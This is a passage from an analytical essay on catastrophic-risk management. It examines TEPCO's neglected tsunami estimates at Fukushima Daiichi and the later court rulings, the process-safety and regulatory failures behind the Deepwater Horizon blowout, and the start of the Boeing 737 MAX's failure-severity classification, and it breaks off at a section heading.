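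The method became the industry's standard, although no regulator had written it. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote guides and gave advice. An investigating commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, later objected that many members of the civil engineers' committee worked for power companies or their affiliates.

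### An earthquake with no precedent

In July 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published its own assessment of the Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides under another. It concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. TEPCO's chronology gives the magnitude as about 8.2. The civil engineers' method started from past earthquakes in known places, so it did not include such an earthquake off Fukushima.

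Seismologists disagreed about the assessment. The government's Investigation Committee, which the cabinet set up in May 2011, interviewed several of them for *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of its final report. Most had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there. Many believed that such earthquakes occurred only where young, light plates met, as off Chile, and that earthquakes followed past patterns. Four centuries of records suggested a maximum magnitude of about 7.5 for the zone nearer the Fukushima coast. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a leading seismologist, supported the assessment, arguing that such a short record could not rule out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. The National Research Council adds that two international studies, in 2007 and 2008, had suggested that magnitude 9 earthquakes could occur wherever one plate slides under another. Japanese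 disaster planners do not seem to have considered these studies.

The assessment then went to the Central Disaster Management Council, the government body that decides which disasters the authorities must plan for. Its expert panel met 17 times between October 2003 and January 2006. At the second meeting many members wanted to include earthquakes in places with no record of them, but the final report left them out. The council's staff told the Investigation Committee that they needed persuasive grounds to include an earthquake, because doing so would create a legal duty to draw up plans. The 2002 assessment gave a probability but no model of the fault.

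The civil engineers tried to accommodate both opinions with a logic tree, which gives each rival theory its own branch and a weight. TEPCO applied the results to Fukushima Daiichi, found that a tsunami would exceed the design height about once in 10,000 years, and concluded that the risk of core damage was not high. In the first section, a flood of that frequency was enough to put the invented station over the American guideline for core damage. TEPCO's conclusion could be right only if the plant would survive most tsunamis above its design height.

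### The 2008 calculation

In 2008 TEPCO ran what it called trial calculations for the government's hypothetical earthquake. The calculated wave was up to 10.2 metres high, and because water climbs as it runs onto land, the flood on the site would have reached up to 15.7 metres. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was only 10 metres high. TEPCO also modelled the Jogan tsunami, which devastated the coast north of Fukushima in the year 869.

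| Estimate for Fukushima Daiichi | Wave height (metres) | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|
| Permits, 1966–72: Chilean tsunami | 3.1 | Original design |
| 2002: civil engineers' method | 5.7 | Raised seawater pumps |
| 2008: government's earthquake | 8.4–10.2 (flood level 13.7–15.7) | Further study |
| 2008: Jogan tsunami | 8.7–9.2 | Further study |
| 2009: civil engineers' method, new data | 6.1 | Raised seawater pumps |
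| 11 March 2011: actual tsunami | about 13 (flood level about 15.5) | |

According to the government committee's interim report, TEPCO staff presented the 2008 results that June to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. A seawall could have cost tens of billions of yen. In July, Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question first.

TEPCO staff later gave the National Research Council three reasons for not acting at once. They had no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, neither the society of civil engineers nor government agencies recognised a source of large tsunamis there, and the source of the Jogan tsunami was still uncertain. The second reason is odd because the calculation was based on a government body's assessment, though the disaster council had declined to plan for it. TEPCO and other operators asked the society for the study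 in 2009, and it expected to publish a new method in 2013. Operators would then have needed more time to apply the method and build anything.

The third reason was stronger. TEPCO had searched for sand and mud left by the Jogan tsunami and found deposits north of the plant, at heights of up to 4 metres, but none to the south. But research published in 2001 had suggested that large tsunamis struck this coast every 800 to 1,100 years, and by 2011 it had been 1,142 years since the Jogan tsunami.

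In June 2009 a senior geologist from a government-affiliated laboratory warned a regulatory panel about the Jogan evidence, so NISA then knew of the problem too. The government's committee found that TEPCO gave NISA its Jogan estimates that September, and that NISA did not require any protection.

In early March 2011, TEPCO was still arguing about the evidence. The earthquake headquarters was revising its assessment, and on 3 March TEPCO asked the science ministry, which acted as the headquarters' secretariat, to say that the source of the Jogan earthquake was unknown and to change wording that implied such earthquakes had happened often. The ministry agreed to consider clarifying potentially misleading expressions. On 7 March, four days before the tsunami, TEPCO officials met NISA and gave it the 15.7-metre figure, which NISA had not seen before, according to the government's committee.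 The NISA officials urged TEPCO to move faster but did not order it to take any action.

### Why the design basis did not change

In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guide on earthquake design to deal explicitly with tsunamis for the first time. The guide required a plant to withstand any tsunami that could reasonably be expected during its working life, even with very low probability. But it did not define "very low" or name the earthquakes that operators had to consider, so TEPCO could keep using the civil engineers' method.

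The new guide did not automatically apply to existing plants. NISA asked operators to check their plants against it, but the request had no legal force. Operators dealt with earthquake shaking first and left tsunamis for their final reports. The Diet commission found that TEPCO was due to finish in June 2009 but had internally postponed the date to January 2016. Nobody set a temporary safety requirement for the years in between.

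TEPCO did act quickly on earthquake risk. After a 2007 earthquake disrupted its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, it gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire system that could also inject water into the reactors. Both helped in 2011. The National Research Council found it "puzzling" that TEPCO showed so little urgency about the tsunami figures. Recent experience probably explains much of the difference, since no great tsunami had yet struck a TEPCO plant.

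The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* describes similar priorities at NISA. The agency spent its time on specific problems, including TEPCO's falsified inspection records in 2002 and the damage at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007, and neglected longer-term questions such as severe accidents. The committee accepted that operators and regulators with limited money and staff would have to start with relatively frequent earthquakes. But it recommended that operators also analyse floods, volcanoes and fires, even where these were improbable and the methods were immature.

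Preparations for severe accidents had the same gap. Japanese operators began planning for them voluntarily in 1992 and finished in about 2002, but the plans covered only accidents that began inside the plant. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired a national committee on safety goals, told investigators that his committee had never discussed tsunamis. He had intended to add outside hazards to the second round of ten-yearly plant reviews. NISA made those reviews compulsory in 2003 but stopped receiving the operators' PRAs as part of them.

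These decisions reflected a general belief that Japanese plants were robust. In 2015 the Director General of the IAEA identified a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident of this size was unthinkable. The emergency arrangements support his view. The *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) of the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations describes an official emergency centre about five kilometres from the plant, with no filters to keep out radioactive particles. The interior ministry had pointed this out in February 2009, but NISA took no concrete steps to fix it, and staff had to abandon the building during the accident. NISA did not ask the disaster council to consider a nuclear accident and a natural disaster happening together until three days before the earthquake.

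### How one flood cut the power

The earthquake cut every outside power line to Fukushima Daiichi. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started. TEPCO concluded that the important safety equipment still worked after the earthquake, although the tsunami arrived before workers could finish inspecting it.

The second and largest wave came over the site at about 15:36. Water up to 5.5 metres deep surrounded Units 1 to 4 and ran into the basements through doors, ventilation openings, hatches, and holes for pipes and cables. Most of the diesel generators stood low in the buildings, as did the backup batteries and the distribution panels that any new power supply would have to pass through. The pumps that carried heat away to the sea stood on lower ground near the shore. The flood disabled nearly all of these systems in a common-cause failure. A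 fault tree that multiplied their failure probabilities together, as if they were independent, would have given a tiny probability of this happening.

Without power, the crew could see little of what was happening in the reactors and could not cool them for long. Within 72 hours, three cores had melted, and hydrogen explosions had wrecked the reactor buildings of Units 1 and 3. Another explosion wrecked the Unit 4 building on the morning of 15 March.

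Some reactors fared better. At Unit 6, one diesel generator was air-cooled and needed no seawater pump. The generator and its electrical panel were undamaged and supplied power to Units 5 and 6, which shut down safely. At Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres to the south, one outside power line survived, and workers laid nearly nine kilometres of temporary cable to restore cooling. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and faced a 13-metre tsunami, but its main buildings stood above the water, at 14.8 metres.

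The Diet commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching ground level at Fukushima Daiichi could cut off all the plant's electricity. By 2008 TEPCO also had a calculation in which a tsunami reached that level, but it treated the calculation as too uncertain to act on.

### Was the accident preventable?

The Diet commission reached the firmest conclusion, reporting in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade" and that TEPCO and the regulators could and should have foreseen and prevented it. It attributed their failure to collusion and said the regulators had come to serve the industry they supervised.

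The government's committee, under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, blamed many of the same organisations but was more cautious about whether different actions would have changed the outcome. It found insufficient preparation for tsunamis and severe accidents, and serious mistakes during the emergency. At Unit 1, staff wrongly believed that a cooling system was working. At Unit 3, operators switched off a pump before a replacement was ready, and no water entered the reactor for more than six hours. Crews at Fukushima Daini had tested each alternative before switching to it, though they had outside power. The committee could not say whether earlier cooling at Units 1 and 3 would have prevented the explosions.

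About 180 experts from 42 countries contributed to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, which assesses the plant against the agency's standards at the time. The report expressly does not address legal or other responsibility. The Director General's accompanying report noted that TEPCO's trial calculations had come close to the actual flood levels, and that the company had added no protection while it studied them further.

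The National Research Council likewise said that judging TEPCO's preparations was not its task. It listed measures less disruptive than a new seawall, such as sealing entrances, raising generators and batteries, or keeping spare equipment on higher ground. These might not have kept the flood out, but they could have reduced the damage and given the crew more time. This view seems the most defensible, because two reactors were saved when one generator and one panel survived. Partial protection could have helped a great deal, even if nobody can show that it would have saved the other three.

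The inquiries also disagreed about whether the earthquake had damaged safety equipment at Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The Diet commission would not rule it out, while the government's committee and the IAEA found no sign of serious damage of that kind. If the earthquake did damage that equipment, flood protection alone might not have been enough at that reactor.

### What the courts decided

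Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable for accident damage regardless of fault, so evacuees could win compensation from TEPCO without proving negligence. To win against the state, they had to show that the government had wrongly failed to use its powers and that using them would have prevented the harm.

Lower courts disagreed about this for several years. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, by three votes to one, that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that a government order would probably have led TEPCO to build a seawall based on the 2008 calculation. The actual earthquake was much larger than the one assumed in that calculation, and its tsunami would have flooded the plant anyway. The dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura, thought the government should also have required watertight buildings, which could have prevented the accident. TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility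 responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees* describes the ruling as finding the disaster neither foreseeable nor preventable, but the majority's argument required only that it was not preventable.

Other courts followed the Supreme Court in clearing the state. In one case described by TRT World, the Tokyo District Court had held both the state and TEPCO responsible in 2018 and awarded 59 million yen. The Tokyo High Court later cleared the state, for much the same reason as the Supreme Court, and cut the award to 23.5 million yen for 44 of the 47 plaintiffs. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, on Nippon.com, reports that the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more group lawsuits on 22 January 2026. The High Court rulings in those cases had ordered TEPCO to pay and rejected claims against the state.

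In August 2026, 176 evacuees who had moved to Hokkaido settled with TEPCO for an undisclosed sum and an apology, and withdrew their claims against the government, according to a Japan Times report reposted in nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). On 2 September, the Osaka District Court found the state not liable in another case, reasoning that regulating TEPCO would hardly have prevented the accident. It ordered TEPCO to pay some of the 221 plaintiffs about 90 million yen in total, roughly 3% of what they had sought, according to 张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, a report for the Xinhua news agency. The plaintiffs said they would appeal. The Sendai High Court ruled in a further case on 16 October, and two weeks later Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reported that TEPCO had again been ordered to pay compensation.

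TEPCO's shareholders sued its former executives separately. In July 2022, a month after the Supreme Court cleared the state, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13 trillion yen. The court considered the 2002 earthquake assessment reliable enough to require action and thought watertight buildings would probably have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned this judgment on 6 June 2025, finding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted such a tsunami.

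Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges, but a citizens' panel forced the indictment of three executives, including Muto, for negligence resulting in the deaths of 44 people, many of them hospital patients who died during or after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, ruling that they could not have foreseen a tsunami above 10 metres with enough certainty to oblige them to shut the plant down. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in 2024, and the Supreme Court confirmed the other two acquittals in March 2025.

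### Foreseeability and prudence

The rulings in favour of the executives and the state do not show that TEPCO managed the risk well. A court decides whether a particular person or ministry broke a duty, and a criminal conviction rightly requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Scientists disagreed about the 2002 assessment, and few people had predicted an earthquake of magnitude 9, which releases about 16 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.2. The 2008 flood estimate came close to the actual flood partly by luck.

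The inquiries applied a standard of prudence, based on what an operator should do about a warning that may well be wrong. The National Research Council concluded that operators and regulators must look for new information about hazards and take timely action when it substantially changes the estimated risk. The Investigation Committee added that immature methods did not justify delaying measures against severe accidents.

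Suppose the 2002 assessment, if right, meant that a tsunami would flood the plant once in 1,000 years. A manager who gave the assessment a one-in-ten chance of being right should have put the risk at about one in 10,000 a year. That is as high as the American guideline allows for core damage from all causes together, and high enough to justify installing watertight doors and a generator on the hill while experts still disagreed about the assessment. The manager could nevertheless honestly testify that he did not expect the tsunami, and a court might well find that he could not have foreseen it.

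The Supreme Court's reasoning about the seawall has another drawback as a guide for regulators. The court judged what the government could have achieved by considering the seawall it would have ordered based on the estimates of the time. If a regulator accepts a lower estimate, the seawall it would have ordered is smaller, and it is easier to argue afterwards that the order would have made no difference.

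## Deepwater Horizon and the measurement of everyday safety

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well burst onto the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig about 50 miles off Louisiana, and caught fire. Explosions killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, and the rig sank two days later. About 4 million barrels of oil and gas escaped before BP, the well's operator, stopped the flow in July. BP had hired the rig and its drilling crew from a contractor, Transocean.

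TEPCO had calculated the size of a flood that could wreck its plant, then set the figure aside for further study. BP had given its regulator a worst-case estimate larger than the spill that followed, but nobody checked whether the company could cope with a spill as large as its estimate. BP and Transocean did count injuries carefully. On the day of the explosion, their managers were visiting the rig, partly to praise the crew for having no injuries that cost anyone a day's work, according to Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012).

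### Personal safety and process safety

The Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed to investigate the disaster, distinguished between occupational safety and process safety. Occupational safety, also called personal safety, means protecting people from slips, falls and crushed fingers, and companies often measure it in lost working days. Process safety means procedures for reducing risk more generally. In the oil industry, this involves keeping control of a well or a plant so that oil, gas and chemicals don't escape.

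Common injuries and blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil and gas from a well, mostly have different causes. Gloves and handrails prevent common injuries but don't help a cement plug hold. A good injury record is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a blowout. The Deepwater Horizon had gone about seven years without a lost-time injury before its blowout. Years without a blowout are also weak evidence, like the invented chemical plant's years without a gas release.

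BP had already had one disaster after a good injury record. On 23 March 2005, contract workers at its Texas City refinery had just returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their injury record when an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting part of the refinery had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. BP then set up a review panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. In January 2007 the panel reported that BP had taken improving injury rates at its five American refineries as a sign that process safety was also acceptable, which had given the company false confidence.

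The same habit persisted offshore. *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2016) found that BP and Transocean measured and rewarded personal safety and had low injury rates, but did not give process safety the same attention. In 2011 Transocean told shareholders that, by its accident statistics, 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, even though the blowout happened that year. When the Chemical Safety Board presented early findings in 2012, Transocean replied that it was "gratified" by the recognition of its commitment to personal safety, according to *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (Los Angeles Times, 2012).

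Process safety can also be measured, because some of its failures are fairly common. A kick is an unplanned flow of oil or gas into a well, and it can lead to a blowout if the crew doesn't notice it in time. Transocean recorded 71 kicks on its rigs in 2009. At Macondo, the crew was slow to respond to one on 8 March 2010. A U.S. Chemical Safety Board presentation describes BP's investigation of that kick as purely geological and aimed at reducing lost drilling time. In December 2009, oil and gas had come up onto a Transocean rig in the North Sea. Transocean wrote an advisory about the incident but did not share it with the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

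This makes Macondo different from Fukushima, where no one could have learned the height of a tsunami from records of routine failures. The blowout and slow responses to kicks had a common cause, so the companies could have learned about the risk of a blowout by counting slow responses, but they counted other things instead.

### The emergency system that nobody tested

On 20 April the crew was preparing to leave the well until a production facility could extract the oil. Halliburton, another contractor, had pumped cement into the bottom to seal it, but the seal failed. Staff from BP and Transocean tested the cement by lowering the pressure above it, and misread the result. The crew believed the well was sealed and began to remove the heavy drilling mud whose weight had been holding back the oil and gas. The only physical barrier left was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting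 blades on the sea floor, and it was open. Oil and gas flowed up the well for almost an hour before anyone noticed.

The crew then closed the preventer, but some oil and gas had already passed it and exploded on the rig. The explosion probably triggered an automatic system designed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. This system had two control pods in case one failed, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found wiring faults in both. The fault in the blue pod had drained a battery and disabled the pod. In the yellow pod, two coils that should have opened a valve together were wired to oppose each other. That pod probably worked only because another flat battery had disabled one of the coils. The system's blades still did not seal the well, because pressure had bent the pipe out of position.

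BP and Transocean tested the blowout preventer's ordinary components every week, but nobody had an effective way to check that both halves of its emergency system worked. Neither regulations nor industry guidance required tests of that system. For much of the drilling, the blades could not reliably have cut the pipe then in use. Counting kicks would have shown how often a crew might need the preventer, but only a test under conditions that almost never occur could have shown whether its emergency system would work.

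### What BP told the regulator

The regulator in 2010 was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department. Operators had to file an exploration plan before drilling and a spill response plan. BP's exploration plan for Macondo, from early 2009, gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. Its response plan for the Gulf of Mexico allowed for as much as 250,000. Government scientists later estimated that the well had leaked about 62,000 barrels a day at first and 53,000 by the end.

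BP's figures were thus more than high enough. But its exploration plan did not describe how a blowout would develop, because an MMS notice had excused many Gulf operators from doing so. BP certified that it could respond to the worst case as far as practicable. Its contractors had a stated capacity to skim almost 500,000 barrels a day, but skimmers recovered only about 3% of the oil. The response plan also listed walruses among the animals to protect, though none live in the Gulf.

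The commission concluded that companies "did not possess the response capabilities they claimed", according to ISHN's *Another oil spill disaster likely without reforms says commission*. It found that neither industry nor government was ready to contain a leaking deepwater well, even though such a spill was foreseeable. BP had to develop and try several methods while the oil flowed.

MMS could have demanded more through environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, but an agency can exempt types of decisions that do not normally have significant effects. MMS used such an exemption, called a categorical exclusion, when it approved BP's exploration plan in April 2009. It had studied drilling in the Gulf before selling the leases, but had assumed that a large spill would release a few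 thousand barrels.

The studies done before the lease sale were too general to cover a single deep well, and the exemption meant that nobody examined the well later. As a result, the company's worst-case figure went into the file without affecting the decision. One argument for the exemption was that MMS approved hundreds of similar plans and had only 30 days by law to decide on each.

### Worst-case analysis in environmental law

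For a time, federal rules had required agencies to analyse the worst case. A 1978 regulation from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that oversees environmental reviews, applied when an agency lacked important information about possible harm because the research would cost too much or nobody knew how to do it. The agency then had to describe the worst case and indicate how likely it was. Courts enforced the rule. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers, before permitting an oil port at Galveston, Texas, had to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo.

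Agencies complained that the rule led to endless speculation, because they could always imagine something worse. In 1986 the council replaced it with a requirement that agencies say what information was missing, summarise the credible evidence and evaluate "reasonably foreseeable" effects. These included low-probability catastrophes, provided the analysis had credible scientific support and was not pure conjecture. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989 and held that the Act itself did not require a worst-case analysis.

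The rule adopted in 1986 was still strong enough to cover a blowout like the one at Macondo. The Ixtoc well, in the Mexican part of the Gulf, had blown out in 1979 and leaked for more than nine months, so such a spill was not conjecture. The exemption mattered more than the 1986 change, because the rule governed the contents of a detailed study and MMS did not carry one out for the well.

The council withdrew all its regulations under the Act in 2025, including the one on low-probability catastrophes. Since 2023 the Act has required agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, but it does not mention improbable disasters. Each agency now relies on its own procedures, and the Interior Department has moved most of its own from binding regulations into a handbook. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much their environmental studies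 cover. An agency that leaves out a rare catastrophe is therefore less likely to lose in court than it was in 1983. Oil companies still have to calculate a worst-case discharge, and since June 2010 the Interior Department has again required them to describe a blowout in their exploration plans.

### A regulator that also collected the money

MMS sold offshore leases, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had likewise promoted the reactors it licensed, and Japan's nuclear regulator was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power. An agency with both roles has a reason to approve projects quickly and avoid imposing costly requirements, even if nobody in it is corrupt.

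The commission found that government had failed to provide the oversight that might have caught the companies' mistakes. In its account, reprinted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), it criticised MMS for leaving many critical decisions to industry. MMS neither required the pressure test that the crew misread nor specified how to do it, and it had no detailed rules for testing the cement.

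The commission did not put all the blame on MMS. Over the previous twenty years, the agency's budget had shrunk or stayed roughly level while deepwater drilling expanded greatly. Bob Graham, a co-chair of the commission, said regulators had lacked "the capacity and will to demand world class safety standards", according to the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011). Capacity and will need different remedies, because moving the safety inspectors out of the agency that sells leases may remove a conflict of interest but won't give them the expertise to judge a cement test.

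Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main association, objected to the commissioners' conclusion that Macondo cast doubt on safety across the whole industry. The institute argued that they were generalising from a single incident. The other co-chair, William Reilly, replied in effect that Transocean and Halliburton worked for oil companies in almost every ocean, so their failings could not be BP's problem alone. The 121 well-control incidents that Transocean recorded in 2009 support him, since they involved 32 operators.

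### Liability for more than a company can pay

Even without a competent regulator, a company might study the risk of a rare disaster carefully if it expected to pay for all the damage. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made offshore operators liable for the full cost of cleanup but capped their liability for other damages at $75 million. The Interior Department adjusts the cap for inflation and raised it to about $168 million in 2023. The cap does not apply if the operator was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules. Even then, a company's assets limit how much it can pay, because it can go bankrupt.

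Suppose an oil company can pay at most $20 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a spill that does $60 billion of damage. A $1 million study would show it how to halve that chance, which would prevent an average of $30 million of damage a year. If the company has to pay for damage until it is bankrupt, it would save an average of $10 million a year and should commission the study. If its liability were capped at $75 million, it would save an average of only $37,500 a year and would lose money on the study.

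Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose a remedy with two tiers. In the first, one company, which in offshore drilling is the operator, would be strictly liable for all the damage, without a cap, even if it was not at fault. The company would have to prove in advance that it has enough money or insurance to cover most disasters. For deepwater drilling they suggest $20 billion, the size of the fund that BP set up after the spill. Requirements at the time were typically $10 million to $35 million, and at most $150 million. The operator could agree with its contractors to share the cost.

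In the second tier, the government taxes the company on the expected damage beyond what it can pay. The hypothetical company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $40 billion in such damage, so the full charge would be $40 million a year. Since the government may not be able to estimate this charge, Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest letting insurers and other oil companies bid to take on a small share of the uncovered damage, say 5%. A bidder should ask for about $2 million a year, and multiplying the lowest bid by twenty gives the full charge. The winning bidder receives the $2 million, and the government collects the other $38 million as tax.

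They think the tax would have several advantages over ordinary regulation. Companies know more about their own wells than inspectors do, and government salaries make it hard to recruit people with comparable skills. The tax would also be due every year, so a manager who might put off thinking about a blowout that may never happen would still have to deal with a $40 million bill. A company that wanted a smaller bill would have to show why its wells were safer.

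BP's case suggests that liability would not be enough. BP agreed not to rely on the cap, a federal judge later found it grossly negligent, and the spill eventually cost it more than $60 billion without bankrupting it. With so much to lose, BP already had strong financial reasons to prevent the accident, but it still rewarded low injury rates and failed to follow up the slow response to the March kick. Liability can motivate a company to reduce a risk it recognises, but BP's managers do not seem to have recognised this one.

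Setting the tax would also be difficult. Bidders would have no more records of catastrophic blowouts than the government has, and other oil companies might overlook the same risks as BP. Because a bidder could also go bankrupt, it has the same reason as the driller to underestimate the worst losses. Anyone trying to insure AI developers against a catastrophe faces much the same problem. If the government checks the bids itself, it needs expertise, and regulators' lack of that expertise was the main argument against relying on them.

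Viscusi and Zeckhauser concede that a high financial requirement would reduce competition and could exclude the most efficient producers. This objection helped defeat reform in 2010, when Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska blocked a bill by Senate Democrats to raise the cap to $10 billion. She argued that only the largest oil companies could then afford to drill. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also accept that no payment can restore lost lives or some natural resources. Their proposal would keep safety inspections, which seems essential given how uncertain the tax would be.

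### Separation and merger

The Interior Department abolished MMS after the spill. By 2011 it had divided the work among three bodies, as Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* (2026) recounts. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing and environmental review, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) handled safety, and a separate office collected revenue.

The department also required operators to have a documented safety management programme, which had previously been voluntary. It strengthened the standards for blowout preventers, and oil companies built shared equipment for capping deepwater wells. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found in 2016 that the new safety rules mostly required companies to complete certain activities, such as managing the hazards they identified, and set no standard for how far they had to reduce the risk. The board also warned that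 the new tests of emergency systems could still miss faults like those in the Deepwater Horizon's preventer.

The board preferred the approach of countries such as Britain, where operators must reduce major risks until further reduction would be unreasonable. They must also submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an installation is acceptably safe for its stated use. This gives the regulator a specific argument to challenge, but the regulator needs inspectors who can find the weak points in an engineer's reasoning.

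The separation of leasing from safety oversight ended in 2026, when Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order on 10 July that combined BOEM and BSEE in a new Marine Minerals Administration. The order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. By November the agency was also responsible for a programme to leave disused oil platforms on the sea floor as artificial reefs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Offshore oil rigs could be 'toppled' off California under Trump plan* (2026).

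The department says that two bureaus duplicated management and support staff, and that one bureau can deploy its experts better. It adds that reviews of Deepwater Horizon traced the disaster mainly to companies' operational failures, not to the way MMS was organised. Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* reports that the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, supports the merger because two agencies administering one law can cause delays and inconsistencies.

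The department is right that the companies caused the blowout, but the regulator's job is to catch companies' mistakes, so the question of how to organise it remains. E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* points out that official reviews after the spill called for fundamental reforms, including separate safety oversight. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated the old regulator have warned that the merger could weaken safety and environmental oversight. The order presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, and the director who pursues them will also be in charge of enforcement. The order gives the director nine months to establish clear internal lines of authority for safety, so how independent inspectors will remain is still undecided.

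Their numbers may also fall. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, describes an administration proposal to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%, while House legislators proposed cutting BSEE's budget by 11%. The order does instruct the new director to expand and modernise inspections, of which the two bureaus together carried out about 12,000 in 2025. But an inspection count has some of the same weaknesses as an injury count, since it does not show whether anyone tested the equipment that matters in a blowout.

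When the department announced the merger in April, it promised "no regulatory rollbacks" in the process. In August it separately proposed easing the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. It justified the proposal as reducing unnecessary regulation, according to Schuler's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* (2026). Alaska News' *Arctic drilling rule would make relief rig optional* (2026) says the proposal would let companies drill without a standby relief rig. Such a rig drills a second well to plug one that is out of control, as BP did at Macondo in September 2010.

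## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

No American rule required BP to calculate the probability of a blowout, but aircraft manufacturers must convince the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the most serious failures are unlikely enough before it certifies an aircraft as safe to fly. Boeing did this for the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner from the 1960s, and the FAA certified it in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

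### One in a billion flight hours

Engineers first list the ways a system could stop working or work wrongly, called failure conditions, and describe what each would do to the aircraft. They then give each condition a severity class, which sets the highest probability they may accept for it.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
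| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope reliably; a few people may die | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of one in a billion comes from old accident records. Airliners then had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion flight hours.

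A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours, so engineers rely on fault trees, as reactor analysts do. They must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophic condition.

All of this depends on how engineers classify the failure's severity. If they rate a catastrophic failure as major, they may accept a probability 10,000 times too high and a design in which one faulty part can cause the failure. Their arithmetic can still be correct, so a reviewer who checks only that will miss the mistake.

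### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some steep manoeuvres they made the nose rise more easily than the FAA's handling rules allowed. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. It acted without a command from the pilots when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had one sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

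After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification with some of its own staff. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as hazardous, which limited it to one occurrence in 10 million flight hours. But Boeing assumed that the aircraft would spend only a thousandth of its time in the unusual conditions where the fault was this dangerous. On that assumption, the fault could occur once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The reviewers called this a non-standard use of the one-in-a-thousand figure, which they thought was meant for choosing flight tests.

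Boeing classed the fault as only "major" if it occurred in ordinary flight, according to a September 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. Such a fault could occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have had about ten a year within that limit. The two sensor failures behind the crashes were well within it too, but Boeing had put the fault in the wrong class.

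### Four seconds to respond

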